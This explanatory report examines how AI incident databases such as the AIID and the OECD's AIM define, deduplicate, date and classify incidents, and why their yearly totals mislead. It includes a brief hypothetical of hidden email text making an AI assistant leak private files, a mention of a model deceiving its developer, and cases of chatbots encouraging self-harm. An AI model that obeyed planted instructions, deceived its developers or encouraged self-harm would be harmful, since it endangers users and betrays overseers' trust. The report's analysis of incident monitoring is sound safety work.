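# Counting AI Incidents: Duplicates, Variants and Reporting Bias

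## What AI incident databases count, and why the totals are hard to read

AI incident databases are public collections of cases in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly caused it. Their founders borrowed the idea from aviation and road-safety agencies, which have long kept registers of accidents. Most of the cases come from the news. European and Californian laws now require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither regime requires anyone to publish the reports. So for most kinds of AI harm, the news-based databases are the closest thing to a running record, and people cite their yearly totals as a measure of how dangerous AI is becoming.

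Incident totals are a poor measure of how often AI does harm because they also depend on how many people use AI, how much journalists cover it, and how each database turns articles into entries.

### Three databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone may submit a news article, court filing or social media post, and a human editor decides whether it belongs. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions around May 2026, and the leaderboard on the database's *About* page credits 3,336 of them (57%) to the lead editor, Daniel Atherton. If he submitted fewer reports, the database would probably record fewer incidents, even if just as many occurred.

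The AIID held 1,460 incidents around May 2026. By September, the highest incident identifier on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697. When editors merge two records, they retire one identifier and redirect it to the other, so the true count was probably a little lower.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that cover the same event. Language models sort the AI-related clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and software then groups similar events. AIM is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event.

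In May 2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. On 5 December 2026 the OECD gave a combined total of about 19,660, up from about 19,533 around four days earlier, or roughly 30 more a day. If incidents still make up the same share as in May, there are now roughly 12,500 of them, and quoting 19,660 as the number of "AI incidents" overstates it by more than half.

The third collection is AIAAIC, which stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, founded it in 2019 as an independent public-interest project, and it publishes its repository as a spreadsheet that anyone can copy and filter. Its scope is wider than that of the other two and can include controversies, as well as algorithms and automated processes that few people would call AI.

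### From article to record

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC ran a story about an AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and writes up the notes. The scribe had falsely noted that a patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The ABC article is a *report*, meaning one source document. The false note about the patient is the *incident*. The AIID's entry for it, number 1695, is the *record*, with a title, a date and a short description that an editor wrote.

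If a newspaper picks up the story or the patient sues, an editor attaches the new document to record 1695 and the incident count does not change, under the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Record 10, about scheduling software at Starbucks, has nine reports and still counts as one incident.

Now suppose the same scribe falsely records a drug habit for a second patient. That is a new incident, and it is a *variant* of the first because the system, cause and harm are alike (the full test comes later). If a research paper warns that scribes could make this error, but no patient has yet been affected, the AIID calls the risk an *issue* and the OECD calls it a *hazard*.

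The AIID counts near harm as an incident, whereas the OECD requires actual harm and classifies an event that could plausibly have led to harm as a hazard. A near miss can therefore raise the AIID's incident count but not the OECD's. Both totals also include allegations, since neither the AIID's editors nor the OECD verify every claim in the articles they store.

Records also differ greatly in scale. Number 1695 concerns one patient. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes record 1179, in which a hiring platform reportedly exposed the data of around 64 million job applicants, and record 1236, an investment-fraud network that has operated across many jurisdictions since about 2020. Each of these records adds one to the total. A fake video of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys is part of that network but also has its own record.

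### The totals in public use

The most widely circulated figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) takes its series for 2012 to 2025 from the AI Index. Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reports that incidents rose 50% year-over-year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024.

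These look like three witnesses. They are one: every figure in that paragraph goes back to the AIID.

The totals also come from different days, which matters because editors keep adding old events. In September 2026, they created a record for a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, a story that a local television station had run in October 2022. Such additions raise the total for the year of the event, so a yearly figure means little without the date of the *snapshot* (the dated copy of the database) it came from.

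The rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 is 55%. But The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) had already found 265 incidents for 2024 in the live database in July 2025, so the 233 in the April 2026 edition of the AI Index is probably an older figure that the editors carried forward. Using 265 instead reduces the rise to 37%. Voice&Data (2026) reported a different count for 2025, 346, by researchers at the news site Cybernews, which would mean a 31% rise from 265. None of these percentages is right, because a fair comparison needs counts taken equally long after each year, and the 2025 figures were still new when people began to quote them. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data both warn in footnotes that figures for past years change, but headlines rarely include the warning.

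A dataset on the data site Baselight, copied from an earlier edition of Our World in Data, drew on AIAAIC, which is not the source for the current chart. Joining the old series to the new one therefore combines two databases with different rules. The word "controversies" in the current chart's title looks like a leftover from the earlier edition.

Stanford HAI reports that AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months. The peak month alone had more incidents than the AIID recorded for all of 2025. Yet the OECD states on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The number of incidents can rise while their share falls because news about AI of every kind has grown. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD study of the data, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's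 share changes.

Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The total number of incidents doesn't show how much of the rise is due to that scrutiny.

### Four factors in one number

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI systems, how often each use does harm, and how likely an incident is to reach the record. Duplication adds a fourth. Together they give an identity:

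**Records = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × reporting probability × records per reported event**

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. *Reporting probability* is the chance that an incident ends up in the database. The last factor equals one when every event in the database has exactly one record. It rises when the database splits one event across two records (a *missed merge*) or stores an article about a general pattern as if it were an incident (a *composite narrative*). It falls when an editor or a program combines two different events in one record (a *wrong merge*).

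The identity is records = exposure × (events / exposure) × (reported events / events) × (records / reported events). It is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except records. Anyone who uses it to explain a rising total has to say which factor rose.

In an invented example, use of an AI system triples between two years, harm per use falls by 40%, greater attention from journalists raises the probability of reporting by half, and duplication stays the same.

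| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 500 million | 1,500 million | × 3 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 2 | 1.2 | × 0.6 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,800 | × 1.8 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Events that reach the database | 100 | 270 | × 2.7 |
| Records per reported event | 1.2 | 1.2 | × 1 |
| Records | 120 | 324 | × 2.7 |

The headline would be that incidents have nearly tripled, but that factor of 2.7 measures neither the risk per use, which has fallen by 40%, nor the number of people harmed, which has grown by 80%. A person deciding whether to use the system should care about the risk per use, while a health service that has to treat the injured should care about the number of people harmed.

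Very different changes can produce the same 2.7-fold increase in records. If use stays constant while harm per use rises by a factor of 1.8 and the probability of reporting by 1.5, records multiply by 2.7 and each use is nearly twice as dangerous. Records can also multiply by 2.7 with no change in use or safety, if the probability of reporting rises by a factor of 1.8 and less careful merging of duplicates raises the number of records per event by a factor of 1.5.

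Something close to the first pattern may have happened with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Working mainly from figures that OpenAI had published, they put the total at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and the number of harmful conversations at about 2.4 million and 4 million. By these estimates, exposure tripled while harmful conversations increased by a factor of about 1.7, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

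The database counts were far more alarming. Matching records rose from 2 to 12 in AIID and from 8 to 77 in AIM. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives from the AIM records, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These numbers are tiny compared with the estimated millions of conversations, and a few more news stories can multiply them.

The estimate of falling harm per use is uncertain because it applies OpenAI's grading of its own models to every other company's chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues ran their rough error margins through a simulation, 59% of the weight went to exposure rising while harm per use fell, about 10% to harm per use rising while exposure held steady or rose, and most of the rest to no clear verdict. The simulation therefore supports safer conversations only as a best guess.

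That question concerned a single kind of system, with a natural unit of exposure. The yearly totals combine self-driving cars, medical scribes, face recognition and deepfake scams, so each total is a sum of many such products, one for every kind of system. Their units of exposure, such as miles and conversations, can't be added together. The mix also changes. Booth reports that since 2023 incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those from autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and it is hard to see what that measure could be for a total that covers all of AI.

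## Deciding what qualifies as an incident and how to classify it

An event counts toward an incident total only after an editor or a program decides that it qualifies, and toward a category total only after someone labels it. Both decisions follow written rules, so changing the rules can change a total even when the events are the same.

### The AIID's five questions

The October 2026 version of Atherton and McGregor's guide lists five questions for AIID editors to ask about a new article. Does it describe a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the event? Did anyone suffer harm or come close to it? Does at least one source support the essential facts? If any answer is no, the editor normally classifies the article as an issue or leaves it out of the database.

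For causation, editors use a but-for test. An event passes if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without what the AI system did or failed to do. The system need not be the main cause, and it need not have malfunctioned. A deepfake that worked exactly as a fraudster intended passes the test. A leak of employee data that a company had collected for an AI project fails it if ordinary access controls were to blame, because the system itself did nothing to cause the leak, even though there might have been no data to leak without the project.

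An event counts as near harm only if the AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. The editors record an incident if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. A factory's near-harm count could therefore fall after it installed automatic cut-offs, even if its robots malfunctioned just as often.

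Atherton and McGregor list several kinds of material presumed to fall outside the incident collection: forecasts, general criticism of a technology, model errors that stay inside testing or private drafts, attack demonstrations without a victim, routine downtime, stories in which AI is only a label, and aggregate claims that cannot be broken down into identifiable events. Editors can still include such material when a source documents a concrete event that passes the tests.

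Suppose a chatbot goes offline for an afternoon and thousands of users complain. The outage is a specific event involving a known AI system, but it doesn't qualify as an incident because the users suffered only inconvenience, however many of them complained. It would qualify if it had interrupted emergency care.

Suppose a lawyer's drafting tool invents a court case and a colleague notices before the brief is filed. The AIID normally treats this as a product error or an issue. Once the firm files the brief, the false citation becomes an incident, even if the firm corrects it the next day. This line is harder to defend than the one for outages, because editors count it as near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, and the colleague did much the same thing. The difference seems to be that the scam had reached its target, whereas the draft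 had not left the office. A count of AI-generated legal errors therefore depends on how well firms check their drafts as well as on how often the tools invent cases.

Suppose researchers show that hidden text in an email can make an AI assistant reveal private files, using only their own test accounts. This is an issue, not an incident, because nobody outside the test was in danger. It becomes an incident when a criminal uses the trick on a real company. A failed attempt can also count if there was a credible prospect of harm and something independent of the assistant prevented it. If the assistant's own filter blocked the attack, the attempt probably would not count under the near-harm rule.

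The guide applies to new records and to old ones that editors revise, so many existing records still follow earlier guidance. Mengesha and colleagues looked at the 12 AIID records for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. Six were about individuals, three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers, and three were composite narratives. An editor who applied the current exclusions strictly might keep only the six about individuals.

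### How AIM tells an incident from a hazard

Under the OECD's definition, an event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. These are injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The scam that the bank employee stopped would be an incident in the AIID but only a hazard in AIM, because it led to none of these harms.

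AIM applies these definitions using two language models. The smaller one, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each AI-related news event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger one, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest. Next, the same two models classify each article about the event from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If no article describes an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.

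Because the vote depends on how newspapers write about an event, it can classify a real injury as a hazard. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, two local newspapers might report the injury while three national outlets mention it in passing in articles about what such robots might do. If the models label those three articles as hazards, the event is classified as a hazard by three votes to two, and AIM's incident count is one too low.

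Small errors in the filter also matter because it rejects nearly everything. The OECD reports that AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day, and says in one place that around 10 pass the filter and in another that an average of 30 do. If 30 a day truly qualify and the models find them all, wrongly accepting 1% of the other 970 would add about ten false records a day and inflate the total by about a third. The OECD's methodology page gives no error rates for the current models, though the OECD did publish some for the software they replaced.

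### The break in November 2024

Until November 2024, AIM used a different definition of an incident and a different kind of program. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, an incident was an unexpected or unintended event involving AI that led to harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance". Poor performance alone could therefore qualify, but a deepfake scam that worked as intended did not clearly fit the definition. A hazard was one level on a severity scale that also included death, serious injury and non-physical harm.

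For each sentence that named two entities, such as Tesla and Autopilot, the program estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. In the OECD's test, 89% of the examples it flagged were genuine incidents (its precision), and it flagged 90% of the genuine incidents (its recall). Genuine incidents made up 245 of the 339 test examples. The figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 27 of the other 94, which its developers had chosen to resemble incidents. Incidents are far rarer in ordinary news, so false alarms could make up a much larger share of what the program flagged there.

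The OECD was still relabelling the older records with the new method in early December 2026, according to its page. A series that crosses November 2024 may therefore mix labels from both methods, and the total for 2023 can differ between snapshots from 2024 and 2026.

Finishing the relabelling won't make the years fully comparable either. As the OECD describes it, the relabelling covers incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected, so it doesn't add events that the old program missed. An event from 2023 is therefore counted only if both the old program and the new models picked it up, while only the new models screen events from 2025.

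In an invented example, 1,000 events meet the current definition in each year, and each method finds 80% of the qualifying events it examines. For 2023, the old program accepted 800 qualifying events and 400 that don't meet the definition, giving 1,200 records. For 2025, the new models accepted 800 qualifying events and 100 that don't meet it. When the new models recheck the 1,200 records for 2023, they keep 640 of the 800 qualifying events and 40 of the other 400.

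| | 2023 | 2025 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that meet the definition | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| AIM records before relabelling | 1,200 | 900 | −25% |
| AIM records after relabelling | 680 | 900 | +32% |

There is now a false rise instead of a false fall. The distortion would be smaller if both methods tended to miss the same events, but nobody can check that from AIM's records alone. The safest trend to draw from those records starts after November 2024.

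### Six hundred labour incidents, or 57

Anyone measuring how often AI harms workers must also decide which incidents concern labour. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases on 1 August 2024 and counted 600 such incidents in AIM and 57 in the AIID.

The two numbers measure different things. The AIM figure covers the United States from January 2023 and includes every record that software had tagged as affecting workers. The AIID figure comes from the whole database, which then held 721 incidents across all years and countries. Ledford searched it for words such as "hiring" and "workplace" and found 126 incidents, then read the reports and kept those in which AI had already harmed workers or put their well-being at risk on the job.

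Of the 600 AIM records, 35% were labeled "future threat", and removing them leaves about 390. The workers tag also covered people who build AI systems, including engineers under pressure at AI companies, whereas Ledford excluded the internal affairs of such companies from the AIID set.

The workers tag was unreliable. In the OECD's test of the old software, the labels for harmed groups had a precision of 69% and a recall of 66%. If the workers tag was about as accurate as the average, some 190 of the 600 records didn't belong there and about 210 others were missing. These errors would nearly cancel, so the total could be close to right even though almost a third of the records were wrongly tagged. Those records could still mislead anyone who used them to decide which industries need attention.

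Even within a single database, the AIID, the number of labour incidents depends heavily on the counting method. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did, partly because the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements. The keyword search alone would have given 126 labour incidents, more than twice as many as Ledford kept after reading them.

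### Taxonomies that cover part of the database

In this field, a taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning them. The AIID hosts several, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that describes the harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), describes what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of more than 750 incidents in the database, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) reports that there was still no taxonomy covering the full database. A percentage calculated from CSET's labels describes only the incidents its annotators had labeled, and the rest may differ.

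CSET also has its own test for AI harm, which requires that an identifiable entity experienced harm, or the risk of it, that an analyst can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Some incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) fail this test, so the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show each category twice, once for all annotated incidents and once for those that pass. Information and communication is the largest sector in both, with 82 incidents in the full list and 59 that pass. Arts and entertainment is second in the full list, with 35 incidents to transport's 28, but falls behind transport, 19 to 21, when only incidents that pass are counted. Education drops from 15 to 6.

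GMF is hard to apply to incidents in which nothing technical went wrong. A deepfake generator that produces a convincing fake has done what its user wanted, so there is no technical failure to classify. Paeth and colleagues suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to such cases, so a chart of GMF failure causes leaves out much deliberate misuse. Annotators also mark each GMF label as "known" or "potential", because news reports seldom reveal how a system worked. Including the potential labels gives a larger total than counting only the known ones.

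Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that if a taxonomy of methods had been written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the categories fixes that problem, but the new figures can't then be compared with those from earlier years.

### Classifying with a language model

Software can at least classify every record. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. The tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The same page includes a warning that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation.

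In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents under five taxonomies. For taxonomies with ordered levels, the team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Agreement was 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels and only 0.31 on the severity of harm.

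The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of answers. The team tested eight language models against those answers. Several models matched or beat the human scores on severity, causes and broad type of risk, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human scores on all five taxonomies.

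That result probably overstates the model's performance. The team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to develop them, and a single changed answer moves some scores by ten percentage points. The models also had an easier target than the reviewers did, because discussion had removed some individual errors from the agreed answers. On another page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts. The experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, so comparable agreement is still low. A chart from the tracker that shows incidents becoming more severe is therefore weak evidence unless the reader also examines the incidents themselves.

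The Initiative plans to reclassify the whole AIID with a new model and new instructions. This will change the tracker's category totals for every past year at once, much as AIM's labels have changed.

### One category, several tags and changing names

Even accurate labels can mislead if each incident gets only one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 incidents involving children and gives each a single primary failure, the one closest to the harm. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The paper codes this as a reliability failure. It was also an organisational failure, because nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, but the paper's totals exclude contributing failures.

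Jiao and colleagues attributed 196 incidents primarily to failures in the model's behaviour, 779 to the way people deployed and governed the system, and 297 to misuse. They conclude that child safety depends on much more than better models, which may well be right, but the count of 196 excludes every incident in which a model's error contributed without being the closest cause. Agreement between the coders on failure types was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, only just enough for tentative conclusions. The coders disagreed most over neighbouring categories within the same broad group, such as malicious and improper use, so the broad totals are more trustworthy than the detailed ones. Because 86% of the incidents came from AIM, the study's yearly trend also spans the November 2024 break.

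An invented set of 100 incidents shows how much the rule matters. Only the technology failed in 40 of them, only the organisation using it failed in 35, and both failed in 25.

| Rule | Technical failures | Organisational failures |
|---|---|---|
| One label; coders choose "technical" in 20 of the 25 mixed cases | 60 | 40 |
| One label; coders choose "organisational" in 20 of the 25 | 45 | 55 |
| Every label that applies | 65 | 60 |

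When coders must choose one cause per incident, the leading cause changes with their habits. Allowing several labels avoids this, but the totals then add up to more than the number of incidents, so they are not shares of a whole. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI incidents, allowed annotators to give each record up to five labels. On a sample of 300 records, a language model's labels matched those of each of the two annotators more closely than the annotators' labels matched each other.

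The AIID's editors also attach reusable tags for companies, systems and harmed groups. Atherton and McGregor ask them to pair each specific name with a general class, so that an incident at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also carries the tag "Law firms". If editors add that tag to twenty old records, the database's count of incidents involving law firms rises by up to twenty.

Tags can also create false trends. New records should name the type of system involved whenever the evidence allows, but editors don't have to research missing tags on old ones. The guide recently gained more terms for AI agents and coding assistants. A chart of incidents with those tags could show a rise partly because older records lack them.

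Company totals change when editors merge two names for the same firm. Suppose that 40 incidents carry one spelling of a developer's name, 15 carry another, and 5 of these carry both. Merging the names raises the count under the main spelling by 25%, from 40 to 40 + 15 − 5 = 50, while the number of incidents in the database stays the same. Company counts therefore need a snapshot date, just as yearly totals do. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors against merging a parent company with its subsidiary, or a company with its product, which would inflate a total in a way that the ordinary tools can't undo.

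### How much to let in

The case for a broad definition comes mainly from people who want to prevent accidents, because a near miss can expose the same fault as an accident before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its working definition to capture most events of interest and stay consistent with safety science. Broad rules also help with harms that are hard to prove. Paeth and colleagues observe that annotators often can't tell whether an intangible harm, such as unequal treatment, definitely occurred or only might have, so a database that required proof would leave out many of these cases.

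Narrow definitions suit the law, because a company needs to know exactly which events it must report. The EU AI Act limits its "serious incidents" to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as between 2 and 15 days. A narrow count is also easier to interpret, because people seldom disagree about whether someone died, while they can argue about whether a chatbot's bad advice nearly caused harm.

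Even narrow rules differ. California's law covers some events that cause no harm, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An earlier version of New York's law required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage, but legislators later adopted California's definition. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) lets each jurisdiction choose its own scope, so national totals may not be comparable even among governments that use the OECD's terms.

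Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for a documented consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself, without insisting on severe injury or admitting every software defect. This test keeps out most trivia, but it leaves more to judgement than either extreme would, since two careful editors can disagree about what matters.

For counting, a broad database with reliable labels is the better starting point, because an analyst can remove near misses from a list but can't add ones that nobody recorded. Every record needs a label, however, and in the AIID the CSET annotators have so far separated harm events from near misses and issues for only some of the incidents.

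## Deciding whether two reports describe the same event

An article about a qualifying event adds to the total only if the database has no record of that event yet. Editors have to check, because news outlets copy one another and return to old stories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures and security flaws in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. It drew on 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and the press. Its curator merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Counting the duplicates separately would have inflated the total by about 24%.

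### The editor's sequence

AIID editors start with a search. Atherton and McGregor tell them to look through the incident summaries and the pages for the companies and systems involved, and to try other spellings, place names, court case names and distinctive phrases from the article. The headline alone can mislead, since a newspaper may present a year-old accident as news because someone has just sued. After the search, the editor works through these steps:

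1. If the article is about an event that already has a record, attach it to that record.
2. If it describes a separate event in which the same system caused similar harm in a similar way, consider listing the event as a variant of the earlier one.
3. If the event differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm, open a new record. Link it to the earlier one as a "related incident" if that would help users.
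4. If the article describes no qualifying event, file it as an issue or leave it out.

An editor who can't tell whether two events are the same should keep the article and ask for a review, but researchers sorting thousands of records need a default. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. The researchers told the language model that grouped their records to keep doubtful pairs apart, because they considered a duplicate less harmful than an incident erased by a wrong merge. This is a good way to preserve information, since someone can still remove the duplicate later. It also raises the count, because every doubtful pair that was really one event counts twice until the duplicate is removed.

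### Lawsuits, recalls and regulators' notices

As in the case of the AI scribe, an editor adds a later lawsuit to the existing record, and does the same with a report that adds victims or corrects figures. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local outlet reports the obstruction, and a regulator later publishes a notice that it is investigating. Because the notice concerns the same obstruction, the editor attaches it to the existing record as another report or as a *response*, the AIID's word for a concrete action that someone takes because of an incident.

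If follow-ups counted as incidents, the total would depend on how often people sue and how active regulators are. An injury that led to a lawsuit and a fine would count three times, but the same injury would count only once if the company settled quietly.

A lawsuit or recall can still lead to a new record if it reveals harm that the database had missed. The incident is then the harm described in the document. A recall notice that mentions three previously unknown crashes could justify three records if it gives enough detail to tell the crashes apart.

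Reports often lack the detail needed to tell one event from another. AIID record 711 covers the US road-safety regulator's decision to open a new investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues cite it as a case in which the reporting groups accidents together without a way to distinguish them. An editor can't create a separate record for each accident without dates, places or victims, so a single record stands for all of them. If any of the accidents also has its own record from local news, the database counts it twice, and the lack of detail makes the overlap hard to find.

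### Which date, and therefore which year

Every incident in a yearly total needs a date, and many have several plausible ones. Atherton and McGregor give this order of preference:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date when harm first occurred in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the first public report of harm
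6. the publication date of the article that the editor used to open the record

The last three are fallbacks. Editors should use a legal date only when they can't establish when the harm occurred, and they should explain the choice in a note.

Suppose a tenant-screening program wrongly rejects its first applicant in November 2023. Several rejected applicants sue in March 2024, and a newspaper reports on the case in January 2025. The AIID would count the incident in 2023 if the court papers give the date of the first rejection, and in 2024 if they don't. AIM would count it in 2025, because it uses the news report's publication date. A chart based on when an editor created the record could put it in 2026.

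For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date under which the database listed it, the listed date was a median of 117 days later. In a quarter of cases it was at least 485 days later, so at least a quarter of these incidents were listed in a later calendar year than the one in which the harm began. A jump in the total for 2025 may therefore include a substantial amount of harm that started in 2023 or 2024.

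Vague dates cause another distortion. When Allmendinger and colleagues knew only the year in which a harm began, they dated it 1 January, and they warn that this raises their first-quarter counts. Anyone who charts incidents by month or quarter can check whether many records are dated 1 January before trying to explain a winter peak.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The dating rules work well for a collision but are much harder to apply to harm that builds up over years. Sidhu and colleagues still list when an AI incident begins and ends as one of the field's open problems.

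The Dutch tax authority falsely accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (2021) counts 26,000 families since 2013. But Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* (2022) describes a mother who received a repayment demand in 2012, for benefits going back to 2008. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

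| Possible date | Year |
|---|---|
| Repayment demand to the mother in Politico's article | 2012 |
| Start of the false accusations, according to Vice | 2013 |
| Scandal becomes public | 2018 |
| Cabinet resigns | 2021 |

The AIID page *Dutch Tax Authority* dates the incident to 1 September 2018. The public learned of the scandal that year, but the current order of preference points to the first documented harm, which was at least five years earlier. Choosing between 2012 and 2013 is harder. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the decision process, so the letter of 2012 may have had nothing to do with it. When a scheme existed before its AI, Allmendinger and colleagues use the first dated harm that involved the AI. If the sources show only that the harm was already under way by some date, Allmendinger and colleagues record it as "no later than" that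 date. This avoids false precision, but the incident still has to be assigned to a year in the chart.

The end is just as unclear, because many children went into foster care and families were left with severe financial burdens. An unclear end doesn't affect a count of incidents by starting year, but it would affect a count of harmful episodes under way in each year.

The number of incidents is also debatable. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording one umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each family. A single record is the only practical choice here, because separate records would require a date and some evidence for each of the 26,000 families, which the news coverage doesn't provide. They would also give this one scandal about 15 times as many records as the whole AIID had in September 2026.

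The legal aftermath of an incident does not count as another incident. The tax authority's discriminatory use of nationality data led to a fine of €2.75 million. Dachwitz's *Childcare benefits scandal* describes this as probably the first time a government had to pay for data-based discrimination against citizens. The fine and the cabinet's resignation are both responses to the same incident.

The AIID's record of the scandal, *Incident 101*, also appears to merge separate events by mistake. Two of its six reports are about the city of Rotterdam, which used a different algorithm to decide whom to investigate for welfare fraud. WIRED's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes the system, which the consulting firm Accenture originally developed and Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021. The other report, *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), comes from the same investigation by WIRED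 and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists.

The two cases involve different authorities, systems and benefits, so under the editors' sequence Rotterdam needs its own record. The harm is documented in the case of Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old woman whom the algorithm selected for an investigation in 2021. The investigation took more than five months and found no wrongdoing. WIRED's other main example, a man it calls Oran, would not qualify, because the city picked him in a check on single men, not for his score. Unless another record covers Rotterdam, the database is missing this incident.

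### Campaigns made of many posts

An influence campaign may consist of thousands of posts in several languages. Atherton and McGregor treat the posts as one incident when the source presents a single operation with shared actors, infrastructure, aims and response. Campaigns with materially different operators, targets or periods get separate records.

Editors often have little choice about how broad a record is, because they depend on news coverage. Paeth and colleagues observe that journalists tend to merge events into larger narratives and omit the details that separate records would need. The AIID therefore has broad records such as 602, on Russia's use of AI in campaigns to erode Western support for Ukraine. It also has record 755, on a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because it received enough coverage of its own.

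The October 2026 version of the guide explicitly allows a campaign and one of its events to have separate records. The campaign must be a bounded episode, and the event must have a date, victim, place, mechanism, consequence or response that is useful in its own right. The same article may support both records, which editors should link as related incidents. Editors should not open a record for every post, image or target.

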